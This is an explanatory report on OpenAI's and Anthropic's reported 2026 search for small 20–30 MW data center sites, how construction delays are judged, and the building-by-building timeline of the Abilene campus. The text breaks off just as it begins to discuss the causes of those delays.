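# Delays at OpenAI's and Anthropic's gigawatt data centers and their search for 20–30 MW sites in 2026

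## What was reported in September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, run their AI models in data centers, which are buildings full of computers with power and cooling. Other firms own most of those buildings. Over the past year both companies have signed up for enormous sites, some of which will draw more electricity than a large city. Much of that capacity does not exist yet. On September 18, 2026, the broadcaster CNBC reported that the two companies were also looking for much smaller amounts of capacity, in blocks of 20 to 30 megawatts. Other outlets took up the story within days, including the technology site Tom's Hardware, which linked the search to delays at large projects. CNBC's sources had instead said that the companies wanted capacity quickly. Nobody in the September coverage specified which large projects were late or why.

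### Megawatts, and who supplies them

The industry measures data centers by electrical power because power limits how many computers a site can run. One megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and one gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Reuters' *OpenAI, Oracle plan 1 gigawatt Stargate data center in Michigan* (2025) reports that 1 GW is enough for roughly 750,000 American homes and can cost around $50 billion, according to industry executives. At the same ratios, a 20–30 MW site, though small compared with those the two companies usually sign for, uses as much power as 15,000 to 22,500 homes and can cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion.

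None of the September accounts specifies whether the 20–30 MW refers to facility power, which is everything the site draws, or IT power, which is the part that reaches the computers. The rest goes to cooling and electrical losses. If these add a quarter to the computers' own draw, a 25 MW site has 20 MW for computing.

A data center operating in southern Norway is somewhat larger than the 20–30 MW sites but gives an idea of what one could hold. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* (2026), an entry in the research group's directory of AI data centers, puts its IT power at 42 MW and its cost at $1.6 billion. Epoch AI estimates that its chips provide as much computing power as about 51,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard of comparison. At the same ratio, a site with 20–30 MW of IT power would hold the equivalent of about 24,000 to 36,000 H100s. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a possible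 user of the site but marks this as speculative.

The computers are used to train models and to run them. Training a large model takes a great many chips working closely together. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference, and a company can often spread it over several smaller sites because users' requests are largely independent of one another. The real estate firm JLL expects inference to overtake training in 2027 as a share of the world's data center capacity. It estimated that inference used 9% of capacity in 2025 and training 14%, with most capacity used for neither, and it projects 37% and 13% for 2030. The projected rise in their combined share therefore comes from inference, which smaller sites can often handle.

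A large site usually involves four parties. The AI company makes the models and needs the computing power. A cloud company buys the chips and rents out their use. Cloud companies include Amazon, Google and Oracle, as well as newer firms known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nscale and Crusoe. A developer finds the land and puts up the building, and an electric utility supplies the power. In the Michigan project, OpenAI is the user, Oracle the cloud company and Related Digital the developer. One company can fill more than one role. In *紧跟OpenAI！Anthropic拟签1吉瓦算力租约，中期目标剑指10吉瓦*, published in June 2026 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 董 explained that an AI company that leases a building directly usually has to buy and run the servers too. That gives it more control over chips and their price, but it has to pay for the equipment.

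Because the work is divided this way, a project announced under an AI company's name may be delayed because the developer finishes the building late or the utility is slow to connect it.

### Four people, or perhaps five

CNBC's sources asked for anonymity because the negotiations were private. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI pursue smaller AI data center deals* (Santos, 2026), the sources said that Anthropic had explored agreements for 20–30 MW in the United Kingdom and the Nordic region, that OpenAI had been evaluating similar opportunities in the Nordic region, and that both had discussed deployments of that size in the United States.

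The three claims do not have equal support. According to 李's *OpenAI、Anthropic开始“抢小单”！AI算力争夺转向20–30MW小型数据中心*, four people described Anthropic's search, and two of them said that OpenAI was looking too. Nobody placed OpenAI's search in Britain. The report of American talks rests on one person, and the retellings differ over who that was. Santos and 李 both attribute it to "another" person, which would make five sources in all. 东方财富网's *数据中心需求生变* (2026), a story from the news agency Cailian Press, attributes it to one of the people already cited, who "understood" that talks were under way. If that wording is faithful to CNBC's, the source may have been repeating what others had said, and the American part of the story is the least secure.

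OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the reporting. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company was building a "diversified compute portfolio" to meet growing global demand. The spokesperson said that different workloads need different infrastructure, and that OpenAI assesses partners on its requirements and on performance, reliability, timing and cost. The statement is consistent with a search for small sites, but also with no such search. Anthropic declined to comment.

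The September reports describe only searches and talks. They don't identify a site, landlord or price, or mention a signed contract for 20–30 MW, so it is unclear whether any of the talks led to one. Nothing in them suggests that small sites had already eased either company's shortage.

The Nordic part is at least plausible, since both companies already had business in the region. OpenAI had wanted about half of a 230 MW campus that Nscale was developing at Narvik in Norway, roughly 115 MW. It did not close the deal, and Quartz (2026) reported in April that Microsoft had taken the capacity instead. The Decoder's *Anthropic is building its first data center team outside the US* adds that OpenAI had put its British and Norwegian projects on hold, while Anthropic was hiring someone in London to work on data centers across Europe. OpenAI may also get some Nordic computing capacity through Cerebras,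 a chip company that runs its own cloud service. Cerebras has sites planned in Norway and Finland and aims for 200 MW of capacity by the end of 2027, and Datacenter Forum (2026) reported that it expects part of this to serve OpenAI. Five months after the Quartz report, OpenAI was reportedly asking about sites in the same region with roughly a quarter of the Narvik capacity or less, and the reports do not explain the change.

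### The word "lag"

Tom's Hardware published its version, Uko (2026), on September 22 under the headline "OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers as massive gigawatt projects lag". The line beneath it reads "Demand is the immediate concern". According to the headline, the companies need small sites because the big ones are behind, whereas the line beneath it attributes the need to customers wanting more computing now than anyone can supply, which could be true even if every big site were on schedule.

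The reported comments from CNBC's sources support the second, because they were about adding capacity quickly. Jabez Tan, head of research at the market analysts Structure Research, similarly told CNBC that a few megawatts at a site that already has power can be more practical than waiting for a larger block. Delays come up only in a passing reference to a *Wall Street Journal* article on Crusoe, which built OpenAI's large complex in Texas and is now investing in smaller facilities. Those were meant to be faster and cheaper than larger projects "facing delays across the United States", in Santos's paraphrase. The passage doesn't mention any late OpenAI or Anthropic project, and none of the anonymous sources is reported to have blamed one for the search.

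The trade publication Data Center Dynamics also covered the story. InternetUA's *OpenAI та Anthropic шукають невеликі дата-центри для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on that coverage, attributes the search to the long time large data centers take to build and connect to the grid, while a site with 20–30 MW ready could start sooner. This reason would apply even if the large projects were on schedule, since a campus due in 2028 can't help a company that is short of computers in 2026.

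There is independent evidence of the shortage. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in the summer of 2026 that the company had to make "hard decisions on what models we actually train", and he doubted that the shortage would ease soon. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*, a news summary from the same weeks, quotes him and lists deals that both companies were signing to get more computing capacity. The headline about the projects went further than the reporting under it, and only the dates of the individual projects can show whether it was right.

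### Twenty megawatts against twenty gigawatts

OpenAI's main building program is Stargate, which it announced in January 2025 with Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and others. The original commitment was 10 GW. OpenAI said that it had passed that mark in April 2026, and it has since committed to about 3 GW more in Georgia and 8 GW in Ohio. The total is more than 21 GW, and a 30 MW site would add about 0.14% to it. These commitments give little indication of how much capacity was running.

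The Georgia site, Project Camellia, is in Effingham County, near Savannah. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026), the company's announcement of July 22, gives the size as 3.2 GW. This is the facility power OpenAI is contracting to buy from Georgia Power, which will deliver it in phases between 2028 and 2032. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Plans 3.2GW Georgia Data Center as AI Infrastructure Spending Surges* (2026), Project Camellia is the first data center where OpenAI leads the design and development.

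In July, OpenAI had not yet settled the site's floor area or given a construction timeline, Van Brimmer (2026) reported in *OpenAI plans to build $20 billion data center near Georgia’s coast*. An initial state filing proposed four buildings totaling 4.4 million square feet. "We're early in the process," said Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. OpenAI also promised to cut the site's draw by up to 1 GW at peak hours, so nearly a third of the planned 3.2 GW will not always be available for computing. The $20 billion excludes chips, which is presumably why it is far below the $160 billion that the executives' rule of thumb gives for 3.2 GW.

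State regulators approved the power contract in late August. According to Bryan County News' *Georgia Power, OpenAI contract approved, plus final DRI report released* (2026), the county had not yet reviewed even the preliminary site plan, and a more detailed review of wetlands and other matters was to follow. With a first date in 2028, the project is unfinished but not late.

The Ohio project follows a more usual pattern. The developer SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center on a federal site in Pike County and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW of the planned 8 GW in 2028, largely from equipment that the utility AEP already has in place. The rest depends on new transmission lines and new power plants, some burning natural gas. Reports from the summer, when OpenAI was still negotiating, put the campus at 10 GW, and the September reports do not explain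 the difference.

Anthropic's total is harder to establish because its deals are of several kinds. ServerNews' *Anthropic и OpenAI переключились на аренду небольших ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian account of the CNBC story, links to the site's own count of $517 billion in agreements for 14.8 GW over 11 months. Anthropic's larger deals include a cloud contract with Nscale for about 460 MW in West Virginia, as well as agreements with the neocloud Fluidstack and SpaceX. Semafor's *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* values these two agreements at $50 billion and $45 billion, respectively. Anthropic also agreed to buy up to 2 GW of chips from AMD for data centers that the two companies had not yet chosen. A total that includes both chip purchases and data center deals can count the same gigawatt twice, because the chips may go into data centers that are already counted.

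Some of Anthropic's plans are even less firm. By June 2026 it had signed more than ten letters of intent with American developers, for over 1 GW in total, as part of its aim to secure at least 10 GW in the coming years. The letters are not binding. 董 noted that they give Anthropic time to examine the sites, and that it may drop some or all of them.

The table shows how many 20–30 MW sites would match the larger projects, assuming all the figures measure power the same way.

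| Project | Size | Number of 20–30 MW sites to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Nscale, West Virginia | 460 MW | 15–23 |
| OpenAI in Ohio, first phase | 800 MW | 27–40 |
| OpenAI in Georgia | 3.2 GW | 107–160 |
| OpenAI in Ohio, in full | 8 GW | 267–400 |

Each company would have to sign hundreds of leases to replace its campuses with 20–30 MW sites, and neither appears to have tried. In September, the month of the CNBC report, The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reported that Anthropic was in early talks to lease up to 1 GW from a single developer majority-owned by the investment firm Apollo. By October, Anthropic was discussing a second $45 billion contract with Nscale, according to DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*.

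## How to tell a late data center from an unfinished one

A data center is late only if somebody gave a date for it and that date has passed. Most of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed up for is unfinished, but that alone is little evidence of delay, because large sites take years to build. Going from buying land to delivering a data center can take more than four years, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Judging whether a project is late therefore requires knowing something about how developers build data centers and which step the promised date referred to.

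### The order of the work

The developer first secures land and applies for permits. Local authorities usually require permits for the building, water and air quality. Even a site on the public grid normally needs an air permit, because it keeps diesel generators for power cuts.

The developer also needs power, either from a utility, which often has to build a substation and new lines before connecting the site, or from on-site generation, which usually burns natural gas. Meanwhile contractors build the foundations, frame, roof and walls, which together make up the shell. They then install the transformers and switchgear that bring electricity to the computers at the right voltage, and the chillers that remove the heat. The cloud company installs the computers in racks. During commissioning, engineers test the power, cooling and computers together and fix what fails. The customer can use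 the building only after that, and filling it takes more time. For one building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* allows three months between the arrival of the first racks and the full operation of 50,000 chips.

Many of these steps overlap. A factory can be making the transformers while the site is still a field, and one building on a campus may be running while the next is a steel frame. Other steps have to wait for earlier ones. For example, nobody can test a chiller without electricity. The opening date depends on whichever necessary step finishes last.

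Electrical transformers can take much longer to arrive than a data center takes to build. Before 2020 they took 24 to 30 months to arrive, and they can now take up to five years, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by Hong Kong's The Standard. Data center developers want to build in under 18 months. If a developer orders a transformer on the day construction starts and waits 36 months for it, a building finished in 18 months stands without power for another 18 months. Finishing the building in 12 months would extend that idle period to 24 months. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, therefore order such equipment well before the walls go up.

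The delays at a New Jersey campus that DataOne is developing for the neocloud Nebius were fairly typical. In March 2025, DataOne aimed to have 25 MW ready by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. Knuhtsen and colleagues compared those targets with satellite images and the companies' later statements. The shell went up very quickly, but late deliveries from suppliers then delayed the work by about two months, and fitting the electrical and cooling equipment took far longer than building the shell. In September, an executive said the 50 MW building was about to be delivered, when workers were only just lifting the chillers for half of it onto the roof. SemiAnalysis estimates that the first 25 MW was ready in October and the full 50 MW in January or February 2026. The full 50 MW was therefore four or five months late, though still very quick for the industry.

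### "Topped off", "delivered" and "operational"

Companies' progress announcements refer to different stages of construction. "Topped off" means the building's frame is finished. Late in 2025, the developer Crusoe announced that it had topped off the eighth building at Abilene, and The Information pointed out that much more work remained before anyone could install chips. Epoch AI estimates that the building began operating in November 2026, roughly eleven months after the announcement.

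"Energized" means a building has a working power supply. It may contain no computers, in which case the industry calls it a powered shell.

"Delivered" can mean at least two things. At another Texas site, in Shackelford County, the developer Vantage promised to deliver the first building in late 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) explains that Vantage will hand the completed building over to the tenant then, with full operation to follow. When Oracle announced in September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings at Abilene, Epoch AI took this to mean that the chips were installed and ready, because Oracle owns the chips there. Getting from the first kind of delivery to the second can take months of work.

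An "operational" site may be running at a fraction of its planned size. Nscale's site at Glomfjord in Norway had 6.4 MW running out of a planned 30 MW, according to 张's *AI数据中心泡沫将近*, an article on the company's attempt to sell shares. "Full capacity" can refer to either facility power or IT power. Abilene's eight buildings come to about 1.2 GW of facility power and 824 MW of IT power, so comparing a promise of 1.2 GW with a report of 824 MW would wrongly suggest a shortfall of nearly a third.

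### Four states

A project with a published schedule can be in any of four states.

| State | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a stated date | The date for a named milestone passed before the milestone was reached | Abilene, where full capacity was due by mid-2026 |
| Forecast to miss one | The date is still ahead, but someone with evidence expects the milestone later | OpenAI's New Mexico site, which Oracle promised for the first half of 2027 and SemiAnalysis expects in 2029 |
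| Unfinished but on schedule | The date is still ahead, and there is no good evidence against it | OpenAI's Georgia project, due to receive its first power in 2028 |
| Dropped or cut back | A company gave up its plan or made it smaller | OpenAI's plan to expand Abilene |

One part of a campus can be late while another is only unfinished, since each building or phase may have its own due date. The promised and actual dates also have to be for the same milestone. A developer that promised a finished shell in June may have delivered it on time even if the computers didn't start until October.

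A data center is late if it misses its original date, even if the developer has since announced a new one. The developer Cloudburst first promised 50 MW at San Marcos, Texas, for the third quarter of 2026, then moved the date to the fourth. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues found that Cloudburst had not started the shell, so it has almost certainly missed the original date. Before that date arrived, the right description was "forecast to miss", because Cloudburst itself had forecast the delay.

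Whether a data center is late also depends on whose plan is in question. 张 recounts that Microsoft ended an agreement with Nscale for a site at Loughton, near London, after grid officials told Nscale that power might not arrive until the 2030s. Nscale was still looking for another source of energy.

### What the evidence can show

Press releases are often the only source for a data center's planned opening date, so they are essential for measuring a delay, but they are poor evidence that the date was ever realistic. For example, a company called Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW "Data City" with 300 MW to open in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no further news of it and no sign of work in satellite images.

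Permit applications can give the number of buildings, the size of the generators and sometimes an expected completion date, but developers change their plans. A missing permit can be more informative than a granted one, because a site that depends on gas turbines can't open on time without permission to run them, even if its buildings are finished.

Filings by companies that sell shares to the public deserve more weight, because executives can face legal penalties for misleading investors. The filings can also distinguish what exists from what a company has signed. Nscale's prospectus listed 55 MW online, including 48 MW in rented space, and about 1,346 MW of signed commitments. But the explanations in such documents can lack detail. Core Scientific, which was converting sites for CoreWeave, told investors in late 2024 that it would begin handing over capacity by mid-2025. As the date moved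 toward the end of the year, it cited permits and a redesign for new Nvidia equipment, and then weather and construction.

Satellite images are good for checking such promises. An image from October 29, 2025, showed that several buildings at Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, had no chillers. The company was due to deliver 250 MW across its sites for CoreWeave two months later. Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that it would miss the target. This forecast was strong because a building full of AI chips can't run without cooling.

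The presence of chillers is weaker evidence than their absence, because a building that has them may still be idle. SynMax, a company that tracks construction by satellite, flew a drone with a thermal camera over a 50 MW building at Vineland that was due to start in October 2025. Cooling equipment covered the roof but was uniformly cold. SynMax concluded that the building was not yet energized. This appears to be the same Nebius building in New Jersey that SemiAnalysis considered half delivered in October, based on its chillers. If so, at least one of the two dates for its first use is doubtful.

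Unnamed sources may know about talks, contract terms and private warnings that don't show up in permits or satellite images. Outsiders usually can't check their claims or motives. CNBC's September story relied on unnamed sources for its reporting on OpenAI's and Anthropic's site searches.

### How Epoch AI estimates capacity

Epoch AI's directory combines several of these sources and is the most useful public record of the large sites. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers find a site through news, company announcements or satellite images, then look for permits and company statements about it. In the images, they look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse.

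The cooling units also give an estimate of the site's power. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment has to be large enough to remove it. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of its fans. The rest is arithmetic:

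IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computers, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of facility power to IT power at full capacity. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI uses 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies, so a site with 100 MW of IT power would need 120 MW in total for a hyperscaler or 140 MW for another company.

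At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and used its model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the flow of water through the towers, which converts to about 212 MW. When the number of chips is known, Epoch AI can also estimate power by multiplying the number of chips by the server power each one needs and adding 14% for other computing equipment.

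Estimating power from cooling equipment doesn't always work. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and arrived at an impossible 1.5 GW for a single building. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't work on them. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 MW would usually have a true value between 71 and 140 MW. It also estimates that its directory covers 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%, so a site's absence from it means little.

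Start dates are harder to estimate than sizes. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI put Abilene's running capacity at 0.6 GW because it believed four buildings were operating. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational there, or about 300 MW of facility power. Epoch AI then halved its estimate and moved the expected start of the last two buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*.

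Even the November date is an inference. Building 8 looked in March 2026 much as Building 3 had looked the previous September, so Epoch AI expected it to start after the same interval, which Epoch estimated at seven months. Epoch has since moved its estimate for Building 3 to late May, making the interval eight months. The same reasoning would now put Building 8's start in late November.

### Is half of 2026's capacity late?

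Most claims about the whole industry trace back to Sightline Climate, a firm that sells data on energy projects. In February 2026 it predicted that 30–50% of the large data center capacity due worldwide that year would not open by year-end. Sightline Climate (2026) was tracking 777 sites of more than 50 MW announced since 2024, with a planned total of 190 GW. About 140 projects totaling at least 16 GW were due in 2026. Roughly 5 GW of that was under construction, and up to 11 GW was still "in the announced stage with no signs of construction", according to the report as quoted in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*.

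Those figures are bleaker than the prediction. Sightline put normal construction time at 12 to 18 months, so a site with no work under way in February could not open by December at the usual pace. Such sites made up 11 of the 16 GW, or 69%. The prediction was only 30–50%, so Sightline must have expected some developers to build unusually fast, or suspected that work had begun at sites where it had seen none. The prediction still left 8 to 11 GW opening during 2026, compared with nearly 6 GW in 2025. Olivia Wang, an analyst at the firm, told Axios that 2026 was on track to be a record year.

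Sightline announced that 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 was delayed, but Latitude Media, covering the same research, reported that 26% of 110 projects were. These measures could differ a good deal, since one large campus may have more capacity than ten small sites.

After Bloomberg used Sightline's data in April, The Standard exaggerated the claim, reporting that nearly half of planned American projects "are being delayed or canceled". Sightline had made a forecast about one year's capacity, and its database contained just nine cancellations in February. In July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, attributed the same forecast to a firm called Currence, with the same 777 sites and the same figures of 190, 16, 5 and 11 GW. This looks like Sightline's dataset under another name rather than a second finding, and the figure of 5 GW "currently" under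 construction was by then five months old.

SemiAnalysis replied in June that its forecast of how much capacity hyperscalers would have in their own North American sites at the end of 2026 had moved by only about 1% over the previous six months. Its forecast for leased sites had moved by less than 5%. Knuhtsen and colleagues blamed the contrast on Sightline's denominator, the total from which it calculates the share at risk. They argued that many announced projects had no financing, equipment orders or grid agreement and were never going to open in 2026. SemiAnalysis treats a project as speculative until the developer has at least two, and preferably three, of land, a definite source of power and approved permits. It generally expects speculative projects to open in 2028 or later.

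A made-up example shows how both results can be right. Suppose ten developers each promise 100 MW for 2026, and five of them have not started building. Someone who counts every promise finds 500 of 1,000 MW, or 50%, at risk. An analyst who never believed those five promises would have forecast only 500 MW. If one of the other sites then loses 5 MW, the forecast falls by 1%.

The second figure therefore measures how much SemiAnalysis revised its forecast, not the rate of delay. A project can miss its developer's date by a year without changing a forecast that already assumed the extra year. Revisions in opposite directions may also cancel out in a total. Sightline's figure comes closer to measuring whether companies keep their promises, but it gives each megawatt of a speculative announcement the same weight as a megawatt of a half-built campus with a tenant.

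SemiAnalysis and Sightline also disagree about facts. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction at their own American sites. Sightline's database starts with projects announced in 2024, so it would miss older ones, which may explain part of the gap. SemiAnalysis is more convincing here because it checks sites against satellite images. But outsiders can't repeat its count because, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes, SemiAnalysis sells its model and does not publish it. Its charge that rivals take announcements at face value seems unfair to Sightline, which had itself separated announced projects from those under construction, though it is a fairer criticism of the later headlines.

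Satellite images don't prove SemiAnalysis right either. SynMax used them for a *Financial Times* report in April and found possible delays of more than three months at about 40% of the American sites due in 2026. The projects at risk included some for Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, and the companies denied being behind. SynMax's finding was also a forecast, and a three-month delay changes the annual total only if it pushes a site past the end of the year.

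### Forty-seven American projects

On October 18, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported a count from RegLayer, a company that tracks regulation. Reporting from South Korea, 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, wrote that at least 47 large data center projects in the United States had been delayed, withdrawn or refused approval since the start of the year. Four days later, Christian (2026), in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry*, wrote that all 47 had "fallen through" and called them canceled.

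The count of 47 combines delayed, withdrawn and refused projects. A delayed project may open only a few months late. A withdrawn one may come back, since Knuhtsen and colleagues describe developers who pull a proposal before a vote they expect to lose, then submit a changed design or move to a friendlier county. A refused project may never have had a customer or a power supply. Without a breakdown, nobody can tell how many of the 47 missed a date and how many were dropped. The count also comes without the total number of American projects, so it can't be converted into a share.

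Other counts are much higher than RegLayer's, probably in large part because RegLayer counted only large projects. The research group Data Center Watch found at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, delayed or canceled in the first quarter of 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. For the second quarter, it counted 45 projects, worth $68 billion, that local opposition had blocked or delayed, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Adding the two quarters together could count some projects twice, since a project held up in March may still have been held up in June.

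Christian also cites analysts at the research firm Bernstein, who consider only about 35% of planned facilities feasible. This percentage depends even more on which facilities are counted, because proposing a data center costs so little. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals of more than 100 MW each worldwide in six months. In April, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, mostly from data centers, though the state's demand has never exceeded about 85 GW. Most of that will never be built, even if every project with land, power and permits opens on schedule.

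## Abilene, Texas: late buildings and a dropped expansion

The campus at Abilene, in west-central Texas, is the oldest Stargate site and the furthest along, so more of its promised dates have passed than those of any other site. The plan is for eight buildings, each with 103 MW of IT power and room for about 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Crusoe develops the buildings, Oracle leases them and owns the chips, and OpenAI uses the computers.

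The project predates Stargate. Oracle originally planned to sublease the site to Microsoft, which would have made it available to OpenAI, according to the trade journalist Caroline Raffetto. In *The Infrastructure of Intelligence*, an interview on the website of the investment firm Madrona, Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, recalls being the 35th and last person called about building the data center. The callers asked whether he could do it in a year, and he said yes, although he had never built anything on that scale.

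### The first two buildings

Crews began clearing land at the end of May 2024 and started vertical construction in September. Thousands of people worked around the clock. On September 30, 2025, Crusoe (2025) announced that the first phase, two buildings, was live. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, an article by Cleanview, which tracks data centers and their power supplies, puts the construction time at 12 months from the start of vertical construction. That is the shortest Cleanview has measured. The first phase took 16 months from the start of land clearing.

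Epoch AI doubts that both buildings were fully working by then. In a satellite image from September 26, cars were parked in neat rows beside Building 1, while trucks and construction equipment were still at Building 2. Epoch AI estimates that Building 2 reached full operation around December 24, about 15 months after vertical construction began. A state filing had forecast the same completion date for the building's data halls, so the estimate isn't evidence that the building was on time. Later images are consistent with the estimate, though, as Building 2 looked as finished as Building 1 by mid-January.

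Raffetto reported that Crusoe's public target for this phase was to energize both buildings, a step before full operation, in the first half of 2025. Oracle began delivering racks of chips in June, so Building 1 presumably had power by then. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that both buildings were energized within a year of June 2024, but this is weak support because it also dates Crusoe's announcement to January 2025, eight months too early. Still, there is no good evidence that the first phase missed its date.

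The chips seem to have arrived ahead of one early plan. Data Center Dynamics, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI and Oracle expected to have 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips at Abilene by the end of summer 2025 and 64,000 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the site had about 50,000 by late September 2025 and 100,000 by the end of that year.

### The other six

Crusoe began the second phase, Buildings 3 to 8, in March 2025 and expected to complete it by mid-2026. TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* gave that date for the remaining six buildings and the full 1.2 GW, and w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* still gave it in November 2025, when the last frame was up. Sacra gives mid-2026 as the date for full operation, so that target can fairly be compared with the date the computers were ready. Crusoe's building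 permits gave an earlier completion date, March 2026, for Buildings 3 and 4.

By mid-January 2026, Building 3 appeared to have all its power and cooling equipment, and Building 4 had about 80% of its chillers. The other four had few or no chillers. On March 24, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the two working buildings. Building 6 still had no chillers, three months before the whole campus was supposed to be ready.

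Epoch AI estimates that Buildings 3 and 4 started operating in late May, but Cleanview, relying on a Crusoe press release, wrote that they were still not online in June.

Oracle's chip deliveries suggest that Cleanview's account is right for at least one building. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, who told investors on September 10 that the company had delivered 131,000 chips to Abilene from June to August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter. The earlier quarter's deliveries were therefore about 69,000. Together with the 100,000 chips in the first two buildings, the two quarters' deliveries total 300,000, which is what six buildings hold. If Oracle filled the buildings in order, Buildings 3 and 4 had only about 69,000 of their 100,000 chips at the end of May, so at most one of them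 could have been full.

Magouyrk also said on September 10 that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer, totaling 618 MW. In late July, Epoch AI had found Buildings 5 to 8 roofed and structurally complete but still being worked on inside, so Buildings 5 and 6 must have become ready in the six weeks between.

Magouyrk gave no date for Buildings 7 and 8. Epoch AI infers a start date of November 1 but cites no announcement from Oracle or Crusoe to confirm it. As of early December, six buildings are in use by Oracle's account, and the last two probably are too.

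The table takes "mid-2026" as June 30 and the permit date as March 31.

| Building | Planned date | Actual or estimated date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Energized by June 2025 | First racks in June 2025; fully operating in late September | None evident |
| 2 | Energized by June 2025 | Fully operating around December 24, 2025 | Unclear, because the date of first power is uncertain |
| 3 and 4 | Finished in March 2026 | Both delivered between June and September 10, 2026 | 2 to 5 months |
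| 5 and 6 | Mid-2026 | Delivered between late July and September 10, 2026 | 4 to 10 weeks |
| 7 and 8 | Mid-2026 | Estimated at November 1, 2026 | About 4 months, or more than 5 if they are still not running |

The delay for Buildings 3 and 4 is the most open to dispute. Their permits covered construction, and from above they looked finished in March, so Crusoe may have met the permit date, or nearly met it, while the computers came later. That argument doesn't apply to the other four buildings, whose interiors were unfinished in late July.

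If Epoch AI's November date is right, the full campus was about four months late. Even so, Buildings 3 and 4 took between 15 and 18 months to build from March 2025, within the 12 to 18 months that Sightline Climate considers normal.

On March 10, Oracle posted that Abilene "remains on schedule" and that any claim of a delay to its planned capacity was inaccurate. In April, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that its data center program was on schedule, as Tom's Hardware reported. Both statements came before the mid-2026 date, so they were forecasts, and they turned out to be wrong if the companies were referring to that date.

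Construction Owners' *Stargate AI Data Center Nears Completion in Abilene* (2026) reported in January that completion was expected by the end of the year, six months later than Crusoe's original date. Claims that Oracle was on schedule may have referred to this later date. In March, Magouyrk also said that Oracle had delivered 90% of its latest quarter's capacity on or ahead of schedule, according to Fortune (2026). That figure covers all of Oracle's sites, and the schedules behind it aren't public.

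Because the buildings were late, Abilene had 412 MW of IT power running at the end of July when it should have had 824 MW, by Epoch AI's estimate. Filling that gap would have taken 14 to 21 sites of 20–30 MW. Even so, Magouyrk said that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra at the half-finished campus.

Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, passed 1 GW in March 2026 by Cleanview's count. Cleanview argues that the delays at Abilene allowed Anthropic and its partners to build a gigawatt data center first, but Abilene was not due to reach that size until mid-2026, so Anthropic would have been first even if Crusoe had met every date. Cleanview also puts New Carlisle's capacity in March at five times Abilene's, which seems to compare facility power in Indiana with IT power in Texas. The ratio in facility power was closer to three.

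### What held the later buildings back

Oracle and OpenAI denied that there was a delay and gave no reason for one, and none of the reporting establishes a cause. The Information's *AI Infrastructure* reported in November 2025 that many gigawatt-size sites were behind schedule and that the companies involved had begun to blame one another, but this was about the industry as a whole. The known facts about Abilene suggest several possible causes, some better supported than others.

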